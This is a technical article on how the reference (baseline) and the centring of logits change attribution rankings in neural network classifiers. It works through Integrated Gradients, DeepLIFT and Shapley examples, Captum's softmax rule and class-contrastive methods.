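# How Baseline and Reference Choices Affect Attribution Rankings in Neural Network Classifiers

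## What an attribution ranking is, and how two choices reorder it

A multiclass classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of three or more classes. The numbers that make up the input are its features, such as pixel intensities in a photograph or age and blood pressure in a record. In a neural network, successive layers of small computing elements, called units or neurons, transform the features. The number a unit produces for a particular input is its activation, and the units between the input and the output are the hidden units.

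The last layer produces one score per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the model's prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With $z_c$ for the logit of class $c$, the probability of that class is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change these probabilities. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) states this property formally, and it matters for one of the two choices below.

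Feature attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to a model's output on one input. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that makes loan decisions, where the attributions show how influential a feature was in the decision on a specific applicant. A large positive number means the feature raised the output strongly, a large negative number means it lowered the output strongly, and a number near zero means it made little difference. Sorting the features by signed value (strongest support first) or by absolute value (strongest influence in either direction first) gives an attribution ranking. Hidden units can be ranked the same way, with their activations taking the place of input features.

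A classifier with three classes has three logits, so each feature has three attributions, one for each class. Most analysts look at only one. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the usual choice is the output for the correct class.

Before sorting the features, the analyst chooses a reference, which is the input or set of activations against which to measure each contribution. The analyst also chooses whether to centre the contributions by subtracting each feature's average contribution over all the classes from its contribution to one class. Either choice can reorder the list while the model, the input and the prediction stay the same.

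### Integrated Gradients and the reference

When people blame an event on a cause, they tend to compare it with what would have happened without that cause. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) bases its definition of attribution on this comparison. But a network cannot run with a feature missing, because every position in the input needs a number. The reference, which that paper and most of the literature call the baseline, supplies the numbers that represent absence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, frames the choice of reference as the question "Compared to what?" and lists the common answers: all zeros, the mean of the data, a sample from the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of the image.

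Integrated Gradients (IG) is the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose. For a model output $F$, an input $x$ and a reference $x'$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The procedure follows a straight line from the reference to the input. At each point on the line, it computes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes. It averages these rates over the line and multiplies the average by the change in feature $i$ from the reference to the input.

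IG follows the whole line from the reference to the input because the gradient at the input alone can miss a feature completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 by $x = 1$ and then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, and a method that uses only that gradient gives the feature no credit. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. IG multiplies this average by the distance of 2 and returns 1, the full change in the output.

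The factor in front of the integral in IG, the input's distance from the baseline, can matter as much as the slope. Ancona and colleagues take a linear model of total capital after ten years, $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. By slope, the second investment ranks first, 10 against 1.05. Multiplying each slope by the sum invested gives contributions of 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, which puts the first investment ahead. Both rankings are correct, but the slopes show where an additional dollar would add the most, while the products show how much of the total came from each investment. IG measures contributions in this second sense, so it needs a starting point, which in this example is an empty account.

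IG also satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness also provides a check on numerical accuracy. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points are enough to bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral. They advise developers to compare the total of the attributions with the difference in output, and to add points if the two disagree. But completeness holds for any reference, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out, so this check cannot show whether the reference was sensible.

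Two other methods use a reference and have the same property. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) runs the network on both the input and the reference, records how much each unit's activation differs between the two, and passes the difference in output back through the layers to the features. Baseline Shapley values, which Sundararajan and Najmi define using an idea from cooperative game theory, switch the features one at a time from their reference values to their actual values, measure the change in output at each switch, and average each feature's changes over all possible orders.

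### One layer and four rankings

A small final layer is enough to show the effect of both choices. *The Sign Code (2026)* gives the general formula, in which the logit of a class is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer plus a constant for the class (the bias). Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and three hidden units, and all the biases are zero.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Logit |
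|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Weight to class A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Weight to class B | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Weight to class C | 3 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Class A wins by a wide margin, and softmax gives it a probability of about 98.9 per cent. Which units are responsible?

A unit's contribution to class A is its weight to A times its activation minus its reference, or weight × (activation − reference). With a reference of zero for every unit, the raw contributions are 3 × 2 = 6 for unit 1, 2 × 1 = 2 for unit 2 and 1 × 3 = 3 for unit 3. Unit 1 ranks first, then unit 3, then unit 2.

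Unit 1 has the same weight to all three classes, however. It adds 6 to the logit of A, 6 to the logit of B and 6 to the logit of C, and since softmax cancels an equal addition to every logit, the unit has no effect on the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues propose a correction for such cases, which is the centring described above. With $C_{jc}$ for the contribution of unit $j$ to class $c$, and $n$ classes, the centred contribution is

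$$C'_{jc} = C_{jc} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} C_{jk}$$

This formula subtracts the average across classes, which is the part of a unit's contribution that is common to all classes. For unit 1 the average is 6, and subtracting it leaves 0. Unit 2 contributes 2, −1 and −1 to the three classes, which average 0, so its contribution stays 2. Unit 3 contributes 3, 1.5 and −4.5, which also average 0, so its contribution stays 3. The centred order is unit 3, unit 2, unit 1.

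Suppose the analyst instead measures from the average activations over some dataset rather than from zero, and those averages are 1.5, 0 and 2.8. (Unit 2 can take negative values, so it can average zero without always being off.) The differences become 0.5, 1 and 0.2. The raw contributions to A become 1.5, 2 and 0.2, so unit 2 now ranks first. Centring again removes unit 1's contribution and leaves 0, 2 and 0.2.

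| Reference | Contributions to A | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Order of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Raw | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Zero | Centred | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Mean | Raw | 1.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Mean | Centred | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2, 3, 1 |

Each row gives a different ranking. Raw contributions from zero rank the units 1, 3, 2, and centred contributions from the mean rank them in the reverse order, 2, 3, 1. Sorting by signed or absolute value gives the same rankings because none of the contributions is negative.

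All four rows satisfy completeness, so it can't be used to choose between them. At the zero reference every logit is 0, so the raw contributions add up to 11, the whole logit of A. At the mean reference the logit of A is 3 × 1.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 2.8 = 7.3, so they add up to 11 − 7.3 = 3.7, as in the table. The centred rows use the centred logit, which is the logit of A minus the average of the three logits. This is 11 − 6 = 5 at the input and 0 at the zero reference, so the centred contributions there add up to 5. At the mean reference the three logits are 7.3, 5.9 and 0.3, with an average of 4.5, so the centred logit of A is 2.8 and the contributions add up to 5 − 2.8 = 2.2. Nonzero biases would not change any contribution in the table, because a bias is the same at the input and at the reference and cancels in the difference.

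The sums also show that the rows account for different changes. At the zero reference, each class has a probability of one third. At the mean reference, class A already leads with about 80 per cent. Contributions from zero therefore cover the whole of A's logit, while contributions from the mean cover only what this input adds to the lead A already has at average activations. The difference is clearest for unit 3, whose activation of 3 is the largest of the three but only 0.2 above its average of 2.8.

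### Why the order moves

In a linear layer, the raw contribution of unit $j$ to class $c$ is $w_{cj}(h_j - r_j)$, where $w_{cj}$ is the weight, $h_j$ the activation and $r_j$ the reference. Only the weight depends on the class, so changing the reference multiplies a unit's contributions to all classes by the same factor. This factor can differ between units, so the ranking of units can change. In the example, moving the reference from zero to the mean multiplies the contributions of unit 1 by 0.25, those of unit 2 by 1, and those of unit 3 by 1/15.

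Centring changes the weights and leaves the bracket unchanged. It subtracts the same amount from each of a unit's class contributions, namely the unit's average weight times its distance from the reference. For unit 1 that amount is 6 with the zero reference and 1.5 with the mean, and for the other two units it is 0 with either. The two choices can be made in either order because centring changes only the weight and the choice of reference changes only the distance.

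Reversing the list completely takes both choices. A complete reversal swaps all three pairs of units, and each choice alone swaps only two. Centring at the zero reference moves unit 1 below the other two but leaves unit 3 ahead of unit 2. Moving the reference to the mean without centring puts unit 2 above the other two but leaves unit 1 ahead of unit 3.

Centring gives the analyst one alternative to the raw list, whereas there are infinitely many references to choose from, and in this layer they can produce any order. Raw contributions from (0, 0, 2) rank the units 1, 2, 3, and from (1.2, 0, 0) they rank them 3, 1, 2. With these two, the examples now cover all six possible orders of three units. Raw contributions can also match the two centred orders: (1.5, 0, 0) gives 3, 2, 1 and (1.9, 0, 2) gives 2, 3, 1. None of these references is extreme, since each lies between zero and the input's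 activations. After centring, the reference can change the order much less, because unit 1 contributes 0 from every reference and so stays last as long as the references of units 2 and 3 lie below their activations.

A reference above the activation makes the factor negative, which reverses the signs of the unit's contributions. If the reference for unit 3 were 4, its raw contributions to A, B and C would be −1, −0.5 and 1.5, so a unit that supported A with a reference of zero would count as evidence for C. If the reference equals the activation, all the unit's contributions are zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a linear model and a person of exactly average height and weight. With the mean as the reference, both features get an attribution of zero, however large their coefficients.

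An analyst may prefer to compute attributions from many reference inputs and average them. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that, in a linear layer, this average equals the attribution from the average of the references. The mean rows of the table therefore also give the result for any set of references with those average activations.

In deeper networks, centring still shifts attributions by one amount per feature, by definition. But changing the reference changes the line from reference to input, and the gradients for different classes can change by different amounts along the new line. The choice of reference may therefore alter both which class a feature appears to support and how much weight it carries.

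### The method is not the cause

IG, DeepLIFT and baseline Shapley values give the same attributions here, so none of the reordering in the table comes from the choice of method. For IG, the gradient of the logit of A with respect to unit 1 is 3 at every point on the line, so the attribution from zero is 3 × 2 = 6. DeepLIFT's rule for linear layers multiplies the weight by the difference from the reference, which also gives 6. For baseline Shapley values, switching unit 1 from 0 to 2 raises the logit of A by 6 regardless of which other units have already switched, so all six orders give 6. The methods also agree for the other units and classes, and for the mean reference.

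Ancona and colleagues prove a more general version for a zero reference. On a linear model, IG and DeepLIFT give the same attributions as layer-wise relevance propagation (an older method that passes the output score back through the layers), removing one feature at a time, and gradient × input, which is the product of slope and value. Gradient × input has no setting for the reference, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it uses zero. An analyst who works with it has therefore chosen the upper half of the table, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

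The methods can disagree when the model is not linear. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally between the two features. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective. DeepLIFT can give either answer, depending on which of its two rules for non-linear units the analyst selects. The attributions can also differ without changing the ranking. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), again with a reference of (0, 0), Sundararajan and Najmi report attributions of 180 and 36 from IG and 170 and 46 from baseline Shapley values.

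This kind of disagreement has received much attention. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Settling on a single method removes this source of variation but leaves the two in the table.

Current papers handle these two choices differently. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) computes the contributions of hidden neurons to the top logit only, because separate contributions to every logit would make the data too large to decompose. Centring needs the average over all classes, so it is then impossible unless the analyst computes contributions to the centred logit from the start. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) compares raw with class-centred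 scores on two image classifiers, and its preferred version centres the scores and then discards the negative ones.

Published guidance on what to disclose tends to cover only one of the two choices. Sarpong and Commey organise the whole field around five specifications, including the reference, but for a classifier they assume the output is the logit of the target class. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, also lists five items. The list starts with the score being explained, such as a logit or a probability, but omits the reference. An analyst could report every item on either list, and a reader still might not know which row of the table a ranking came from.

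## Choosing the output to explain: raw logits, centred logits or a rival class

To explain why a model chose class A, an analyst must first choose which output to attribute to the input features. It can be A's raw logit, its probability, its log probability, its centred logit, or its margin, which is the logit of A minus the logit of a named rival. Attributions for these outputs can rank the same features differently. The raw logit is the usual choice, but it is the only one of the five whose attributions can change while every prediction stays the same.

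### Different logits, same predictions

Take a classifier with logits $z_k(x)$ and add the same function $g(x)$ to all of them. The new probability of class $c$ is

$$\frac{e^{z_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{z_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}} = p_c(x)$$

The factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels for every input, so $g$ can be any function. The two classifiers give identical probabilities, but the gradient of each logit with respect to feature $i$ changes by $\partial g/\partial x_i$. IG averages gradients along a line, so feature $i$'s attribution for every class changes by the attribution IG would give that feature if it were applied to $g$ alone.

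Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made this observation about gradients and concluded that a single logit is meaningless on its own. The same problem affects rankings. If $g$ is a weighted sum of the features, with weight $k_i$ on feature $i$, that feature's IG attribution for every raw logit changes by $k_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Someone who picks the weights can therefore give any feature that differs from its reference any attribution, and so rank those features in any order.

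In the three-unit layer from the previous section, adding 5 to each of unit 2's weights changes them from 2, −1 and −1 to 7, 4 and 4. All three logits rise by 5, so the probabilities don't change. Measured from zero, the raw contributions to A are now 6, 7 and 3, which moves unit 2 from last place to first.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, confirmed on an image network that raw-logit attributions can change radically while the model's output probabilities stay the same. Such a difference can also arise unintentionally. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two training runs could produce models with the same probabilities near an input but very different logit gradients. Raw-logit attributions might then rank one feature far above another in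 one model and below it in the other, even if neither feature affects the probabilities.

### Outputs that cancel the common part

Subtracting one logit from another removes $g$, so the margin $z_c - z_k$ is safe from this problem. The centred logit is too, because it is an average of margins:

$$z_c - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k z_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (z_c - z_k)$$

The sum runs over all $n$ classes. Class $c$ contributes a margin of zero, and each rival has weight $1/n$.

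The log-probability weights the rivals differently. Since $\ln p_c = z_c - \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The gradient of the log-probability is again a sum of margin gradients, but with each rival class weighted by its probability. The gradient of the probability is the same expression multiplied by $p_c$. At a single input, $p_c$ is the same for every feature, so both gradients give the same ranking.

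In the three-unit example, the choice of rival determines the order of units 2 and 3. Unit 3 adds only 1.5 to the margin of A over B because it raises both logits, but it adds 7.5 to the margin of A over C because it lowers C's logit. Unit 2 adds 3 to either margin. The table gives IG attributions from a reference of zero. The last two rows required numerical integration because softmax is not linear.

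| Output explained | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Order of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit of A | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Centred logit of A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Margin of A over B | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Margin of A over C | 0 | 3 | 7.5 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Log-probability of A | 0 | 0.541 | 0.547 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Probability of A | 0 | 0.342 | 0.314 | 2, 3, 1 |

The centred row is the sum of the two margin rows divided by three. For unit 3, that is (1.5 + 7.5)/3 = 3.

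The log-probability row is nearly a tie because of the path that IG follows. At the input, B has about 1.1 per cent of the probability and C about 0.003 per cent, so B is almost the only rival that matters. Gradient × input, which uses only the gradient at that point, gives 0.033 to unit 2 and 0.017 to unit 3, the same ranking as for the margin over B. But IG starts from zero, where each class has a probability of one third, so C counts about as much as B near the start of the path. This raises unit 3 almost level with unit 2. Explaining the probability instead multiplies each gradient by $p_A$, which is one third at the reference and close to 1 near the input. This reduces the influence of the early part of the path, and unit 2 again ranks clearly above unit 3.

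Lerma and Lucas tried log-probabilities as an alternative to probabilities, and their results fit this derivation. They mainly tested Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a convolutional layer by their average gradients, adds the channels up and sets negative totals to zero. In their example, the two outputs gave Grad-CAM maps with barely visible differences, as expected for a method that uses gradients at one input. The maps did differ for a variant that collects gradients along a path.

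Lerma and Lucas also argue that IG has to explain probabilities, because its results for logits would depend on how the model was built and not only on what it computes. This objection applies to raw logits but not to margins or centred logits, because the probabilities determine both. The margin $z_A - z_B$ equals $\ln p_A - \ln p_B$, and averaging these margins over all classes $B$ gives the centred logit of $A$. Two models with the same probabilities for every input therefore have the same margins and centred logits.

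### Centring before or after attribution

An analyst can centre the logit and then compute attributions, or compute attributions for every class and then subtract their mean from those of the class being explained. Both orders give the same result if the method is linear in the output, meaning that its attributions for a sum of two outputs are the sum of its attributions for each. IG is linear because gradients and integrals are, and baseline Shapley values are linear because they average changes in the output as features switch on. For these methods, explaining the centred logit directly takes one run instead of one run per class.

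If a method discards signs, it matters whether centring comes before or after that step. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass. Many analysts also take absolute values before sorting. Unit 3's contributions of 3, 1.5 and −4.5 average zero, so centring before taking absolute values gives it a score of 3 for class A. Taking absolute values first gives 3, 1.5 and 4.5, which average 3, so centring then reduces the class A score to 0.

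| Order of operations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, then take absolute values | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Take absolute values, then centre | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Set negatives to zero, then centre | 0 | 1.33 | 1.5 |

Unit 3 drops from first place to a tie for last. Setting negatives to zero before centring does less harm here because it changes the scores but not the order. Centring first is better in both cases. A strong contribution against C is evidence for A over C, but taking its absolute value before comparing classes makes it count as evidence for C.

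To centre first with Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, an analyst applies the method to the centred logit. The analyst cannot recover the same result from the finished maps for each class, because the method has already discarded the negative parts.

### DeepLIFT's advice and Captum's code

The advice to centre goes back to the first version of DeepLIFT, in *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), which began with a problem with outputs that have a ceiling. Suppose a sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, takes the sum of two inputs, and both have a reference of zero. With inputs of 100 and 0, the output rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and DeepLIFT gives the first input a score of 0.5. With inputs of 100 and 100, the output is still almost exactly 1, so each input gets 0.25. The first input's score has halved even though its value is the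 same. Its contribution to the sum inside the sigmoid is 100 in both cases, so the paper recommends explaining the number that enters the final function.

For softmax, that number is the logit, so the attributions include the part common to all classes. To remove it, the 2016 paper suggests subtracting from each final-layer weight the mean of that unit's weights over all classes. The 2017 paper centres the contributions instead, using the formula in the previous section. The two methods give the same result because centring a linear layer's contributions is equivalent to centring its weights, and the contributions DeepLIFT passes back to the features are linear in the final weights. The 2017 method is easier to apply because it does not change the model.

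In the 2017 paper's experiment on handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues looked for the pixels that make an image an 8 and not a 3. They subtracted each pixel's score for 3 from its score for 8, in effect ranking the pixels by a margin. They then erased up to 157 of the highest-ranked pixels, 20 per cent of the image, and measured the change in the log-odds between the two digits. The experiment did not test whether centring helps, because centring subtracts the same amount from both scores and would have left the ranking unchanged.

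Captum, Meta's open-source library of attribution methods, once mistakenly subtracted a mean in its DeepLIFT rule for softmax. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper recommends this subtraction for contributions to logits, but Captum applied it to contributions to the softmax output. As of June 2026, the code no longer subtracts the mean. Its in-code documentation still does not advise users to explain logits, and the worked example there is an image classifier that returns class probabilities.

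Removing the subtraction restored completeness, but it did not make the result a sound explanation of the probability. The current rule for a softmax module handles each class separately and multiplies the incoming gradient by the change in that class's probability divided by the change in its logit. When the analyst asks about the probability of A, the incoming gradient is zero for all other classes. The rule therefore passes back the raw contributions to A's logit, all multiplied by one number. (The exception is a class whose logit is the same at the input and the reference, where the code uses the ordinary gradient.)

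In the three-unit example, the multiplier is 0.656/11, or about 0.06, because the probability of A rises by 0.656 and its logit by 11. The contributions become 0.358, 0.119 and 0.179, which add up to 0.656, as completeness requires. But unit 1 ranks first even though it cannot affect the probability. If a class's logit rises while its probability falls, because a rival's logit rises more, the multiplier is negative and reverses the signed ranking.

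On a single input, the older code would have given 0, 0.119 and 0.179. These values rank in the same order as the centred attributions, but they sum to only 0.298. On a batch of several inputs, the code took one mean over all of them, so an image's attributions could depend on which other images were in the batch. Neither version explains a probability well. A Captum user is better off giving DeepLIFT a model that stops at the logits and then centring the results over the classes.

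### When centring changes little

Centring may make no practical difference in many trained networks, because of how the final layer learns. Let $\bar{w}_j$ be the mean of unit $j$'s weights $w_{cj}$ over the classes, and let $h_j$ be the unit's activation. Centring subtracts the average logit, which is $\sum_j \bar{w}_j h_j$ plus a constant. If all the mean weights are zero, the average logit is the same for every input, so centring doesn't change the attributions of hidden units or input features.

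Training barely touches the mean weights. For the standard cross-entropy loss, Lerma and Lucas derive the gradient with respect to the logit of class $c$ as $p_c - t_c$, where the target $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient for the weight $w_{cj}$ is then $(p_c - t_c)h_j$. Adding over classes gives

$$\sum_c (p_c - t_c)\,h_j = (1 - 1)\,h_j = 0$$

because probabilities and targets both add up to 1. Plain gradient descent moves the weights against these gradients, so whatever it adds to some of unit $j$'s weights it takes from the others, and the mean keeps its starting value.

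Weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, then reduces the mean with nothing to oppose it. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay rate $\lambda$, the mean after $T$ steps is $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$ times its starting value. This can be slow. A learning rate of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.0001 leave 37 per cent of the mean after 100,000 steps, and more if the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does. But the mean also tends to start small. If the initial weights are independent random numbers centred on zero, the typical mean over 1,000 classes is about 3 per cent of the size of a typical single weight, compared with 58 per cent over three classes.

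The argument fails for Adam, a popular training algorithm that divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Suppose the gradients for a unit's weights to three classes are −0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to zero. Adam's first step depends only on their signs, so it raises one weight and lowers the other two by the same amount. The mean falls by a third of that amount, although changing the mean doesn't affect the loss. Later steps can move the mean in either direction, so they can counteract weight decay, which still pulls it towards zero.

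Whoever has the model's weights can check how large the common part is without running any data through the model. One measure compares the mean weights with the centred weights:

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{n\sum_j \bar{w}_j^2}{\sum_{c,j}(w_{cj} - \bar{w}_j)^2}}$$

A value of $R$ near zero means the class-common part is small in the layer as a whole. In the three-unit example, $R$ is about 1.7, and unit 1 contributes all of the numerator.

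A low $R$ makes reordering unlikely but still possible, because $R can be low even when one unit among thousands has a large mean weight. For a particular input, centring swaps two units exactly when the common parts of their contributions differ by more than their centred contributions do, and in the opposite direction. Units with similar contributions in the middle of a long ranking are the most likely to swap, and a top unit with a clear lead is the least likely.

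### Methods that make classes compete

Another line of work compares classes to sharpen the heatmaps that attribution methods draw over images. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) argue that maps highlight relevant and irrelevant regions alike because they use logits as the target. They propose computing maps for several classes with an existing method and comparing them. In the paper, which appeared at ICML in 2026, they report improvements by a factor of up to two for 18 attribution methods on 7 network architectures.

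The first version, *Now you see me!* (Walter, Vreeken and Fischer, 2025), describes a three-step procedure. The analyst first computes an attribution map for each class in a chosen set. A softmax over the classes then converts the attributions at each pixel into shares. Finally, each class's map is set to its attribution multiplied by its share at pixels where that share exceeds an equal split by more than 0.01, and to zero elsewhere. The analyst can choose the classes to fit the question, or use either the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or just the single most and least probable classes.

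The main test in that version used 12,500 grids, each made of four ImageNet photographs of different objects. A good map for one class should highlight the quadrant that contains that class. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies in the correct quadrant. The results below are for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

| Method | Attribution in correct quadrant: original | With class comparison | Precision: original | With class comparison |
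|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Input × gradient | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| IG | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The original guided backpropagation map is only slightly better than an even spread over the grid, which would put 0.25 in the correct quadrant. The three methods that discard negative values improve the most. IG and input × gradient improve on the first measure, but their precision hardly changes.

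The test favours the procedure, because the comparison set consisted of the four classes in the grid. An analyst with an ordinary photograph does not know in advance which rivals matter. On photographs of everyday scenes, the average gain in attribution on the object was only 0.04. Another test adds pixels in order of rank and measures how quickly the model's confidence recovers. On this test, the scores for ResNet-50 rose by 0.01 or 0.02, but several scores for a vision transformer, another type of image network, fell, including Grad-CAM from 0.54 to 0.51 and input × gradient from 0.56 to 0.51. The comparison is clearly good at finding where an object is, but it is less certain whether it also finds the pixels the model relies on.

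The procedure removes a feature that supports all classes equally, such as unit 1, because each class's share is an equal split. Unlike centring, however, it lets a feature that passes the threshold keep its raw attribution, including the part common to all classes. Suppose a feature contributes 7 to A and 6 to each of two rivals. The softmax in the first version exaggerates differences tenfold, so A's share is almost 1. If the maps keep their original scale, the feature's final score is then almost 7, while its centred contribution is 0.67. Rankings from this procedure can therefore still depend on an arbitrary $g$.

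Earlier methods compared classes inside the backward pass. *CASE* (2025) describes *Contrastive LRP* as an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that compares the map for one class with maps for reference classes. Class-contrastive backpropagation starts by contrasting the target class with its rivals, and softmax-gradient LRP starts from the gradient of the softmax, which weights rivals by their probability. These starting points correspond to the margins and weighted margins in the table above. *CASE* applies the same comparison between logits to class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM.

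### The case for raw logits

Raw logits are the right output to explain when the classes do not compete. Some classifiers assign several labels to one input, such as several conditions to one chest X-ray, and give each label its own sigmoid. Adding 6 to every logit then raises every probability. A label with a logit of zero, for example, would go from 0.5 to about 0.998. A unit like unit 1 would be strong evidence for all three labels, but centring would wrongly give it zero attribution.

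The usual argument for raw logits is that softmax probabilities saturate, but this supports margins and centred logits equally well. Once a model is nearly certain, even a large change in a feature barely moves the probability, and the gradients shrink towards zero. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities but make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM for this reason. Log-probabilities do not help, since the weights on the rivals add up to $1 - p_c$, which also approaches zero. Margins and centred logits avoid saturation because, like raw logits, they have no ceiling, and they also cancel the common part.

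A better argument is that centring can hide evidence that an analyst wants to see. Fur and whiskers may support both lynx and cougar, so an explanation of the margin between those two classes would give these features little credit. Walter and colleagues make this criticism of methods that subtract one class's map from another's. The loss matters when the question is why the model predicts a wild cat at all. The analyst can then explain the log-odds of lynx or cougar together against all the other classes. Adding $g$ to every logit leaves these log-odds unchanged, so explaining them recovers the shared evidence without the arbitrary contribution of $g$.

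*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that explaining logits instead of probabilities improves localisation, and that the gap shrinks as the number of classes grows. The benchmark still uses probabilities for class activation maps, and logits for gradient methods and path methods such as IG. It compares raw logits only with probabilities, so it does not show how raw logits perform against margins.

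Srinivas and Fleuret suggest why raw-logit maps often look sensible even though $g$ could be anything. They read each logit as a measure of how typical the input is of its class (formally, an unnormalised log-density). To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with an extra term that brought this implicit measure closer to the real distribution of images. The gradient maps became more structured and more explanatory, and training in the opposite direction made them worse. The extra term also lowered accuracy from 78.01 to 72.20 per cent in the main setting. If Srinivas and Fleuret are right that ordinary training produces some of this alignment by accident, a raw-logit map for the class "lynx" partly shows which features make the image look like a lynx. That can be useful, but those features may not help the model tell a lynx from a cougar.

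### The trouble with equal weights

Centring also has a weakness, because it gives every rival the same weight however implausible it is. In the three-unit example, C has a probability of about 0.003 per cent, roughly four hundred times smaller than B's, yet the margin over C puts unit 3 ahead of unit 2 in the centred list. Against B, the only plausible rival, unit 2 contributes twice as much as unit 3. In a model with 1,000 classes, the runner-up has a weight of one thousandth, and the centred logit for a lynx mostly measures how it differs from classes such as teapots and lorries, which nobody would confuse with it.

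Equal weights also make the centred ranking depend on how finely the labels are divided. Suppose the dataset splits B into four classes, and the model gives all four the weights that B had. The contributions to A's raw logit and to its margin over any one class stay the same. But the centred contributions of units 2 and 3 change from 2 and 3 to 2.5 and 2.25, which reverses their order. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so the centred ranking for any animal gives extra weight to whatever separates that animal from dogs.

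Weighting rivals by probability avoids this but introduces saturation and, for IG, weights that depend on where the path begins. A margin over the runner-up has neither problem, but the runner-up differs from one input to the next, so averaging these margins over a dataset combines comparisons with different classes. For a single prediction, the margin over the most plausible rival is usually the most informative choice, and the centred logit is a reasonable fallback when no rival stands out. An analyst who already has attributions for every class can produce both lists by subtraction. If the lists disagree, as they do here about units 2 and 3, the ranking depends on the choice of rivals, and a reader needs to know which ones the analyst used.

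## Choosing the reference input

IG multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference, so a pixel with the same value in both gets no attribution, however much the model relies on it. A black reference therefore gives black pixels no attribution, and a reference of any other single colour does the same to pixels of that colour. In Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee's *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an attribution map for a photograph of a killer whale leaves out the whale's black parts.

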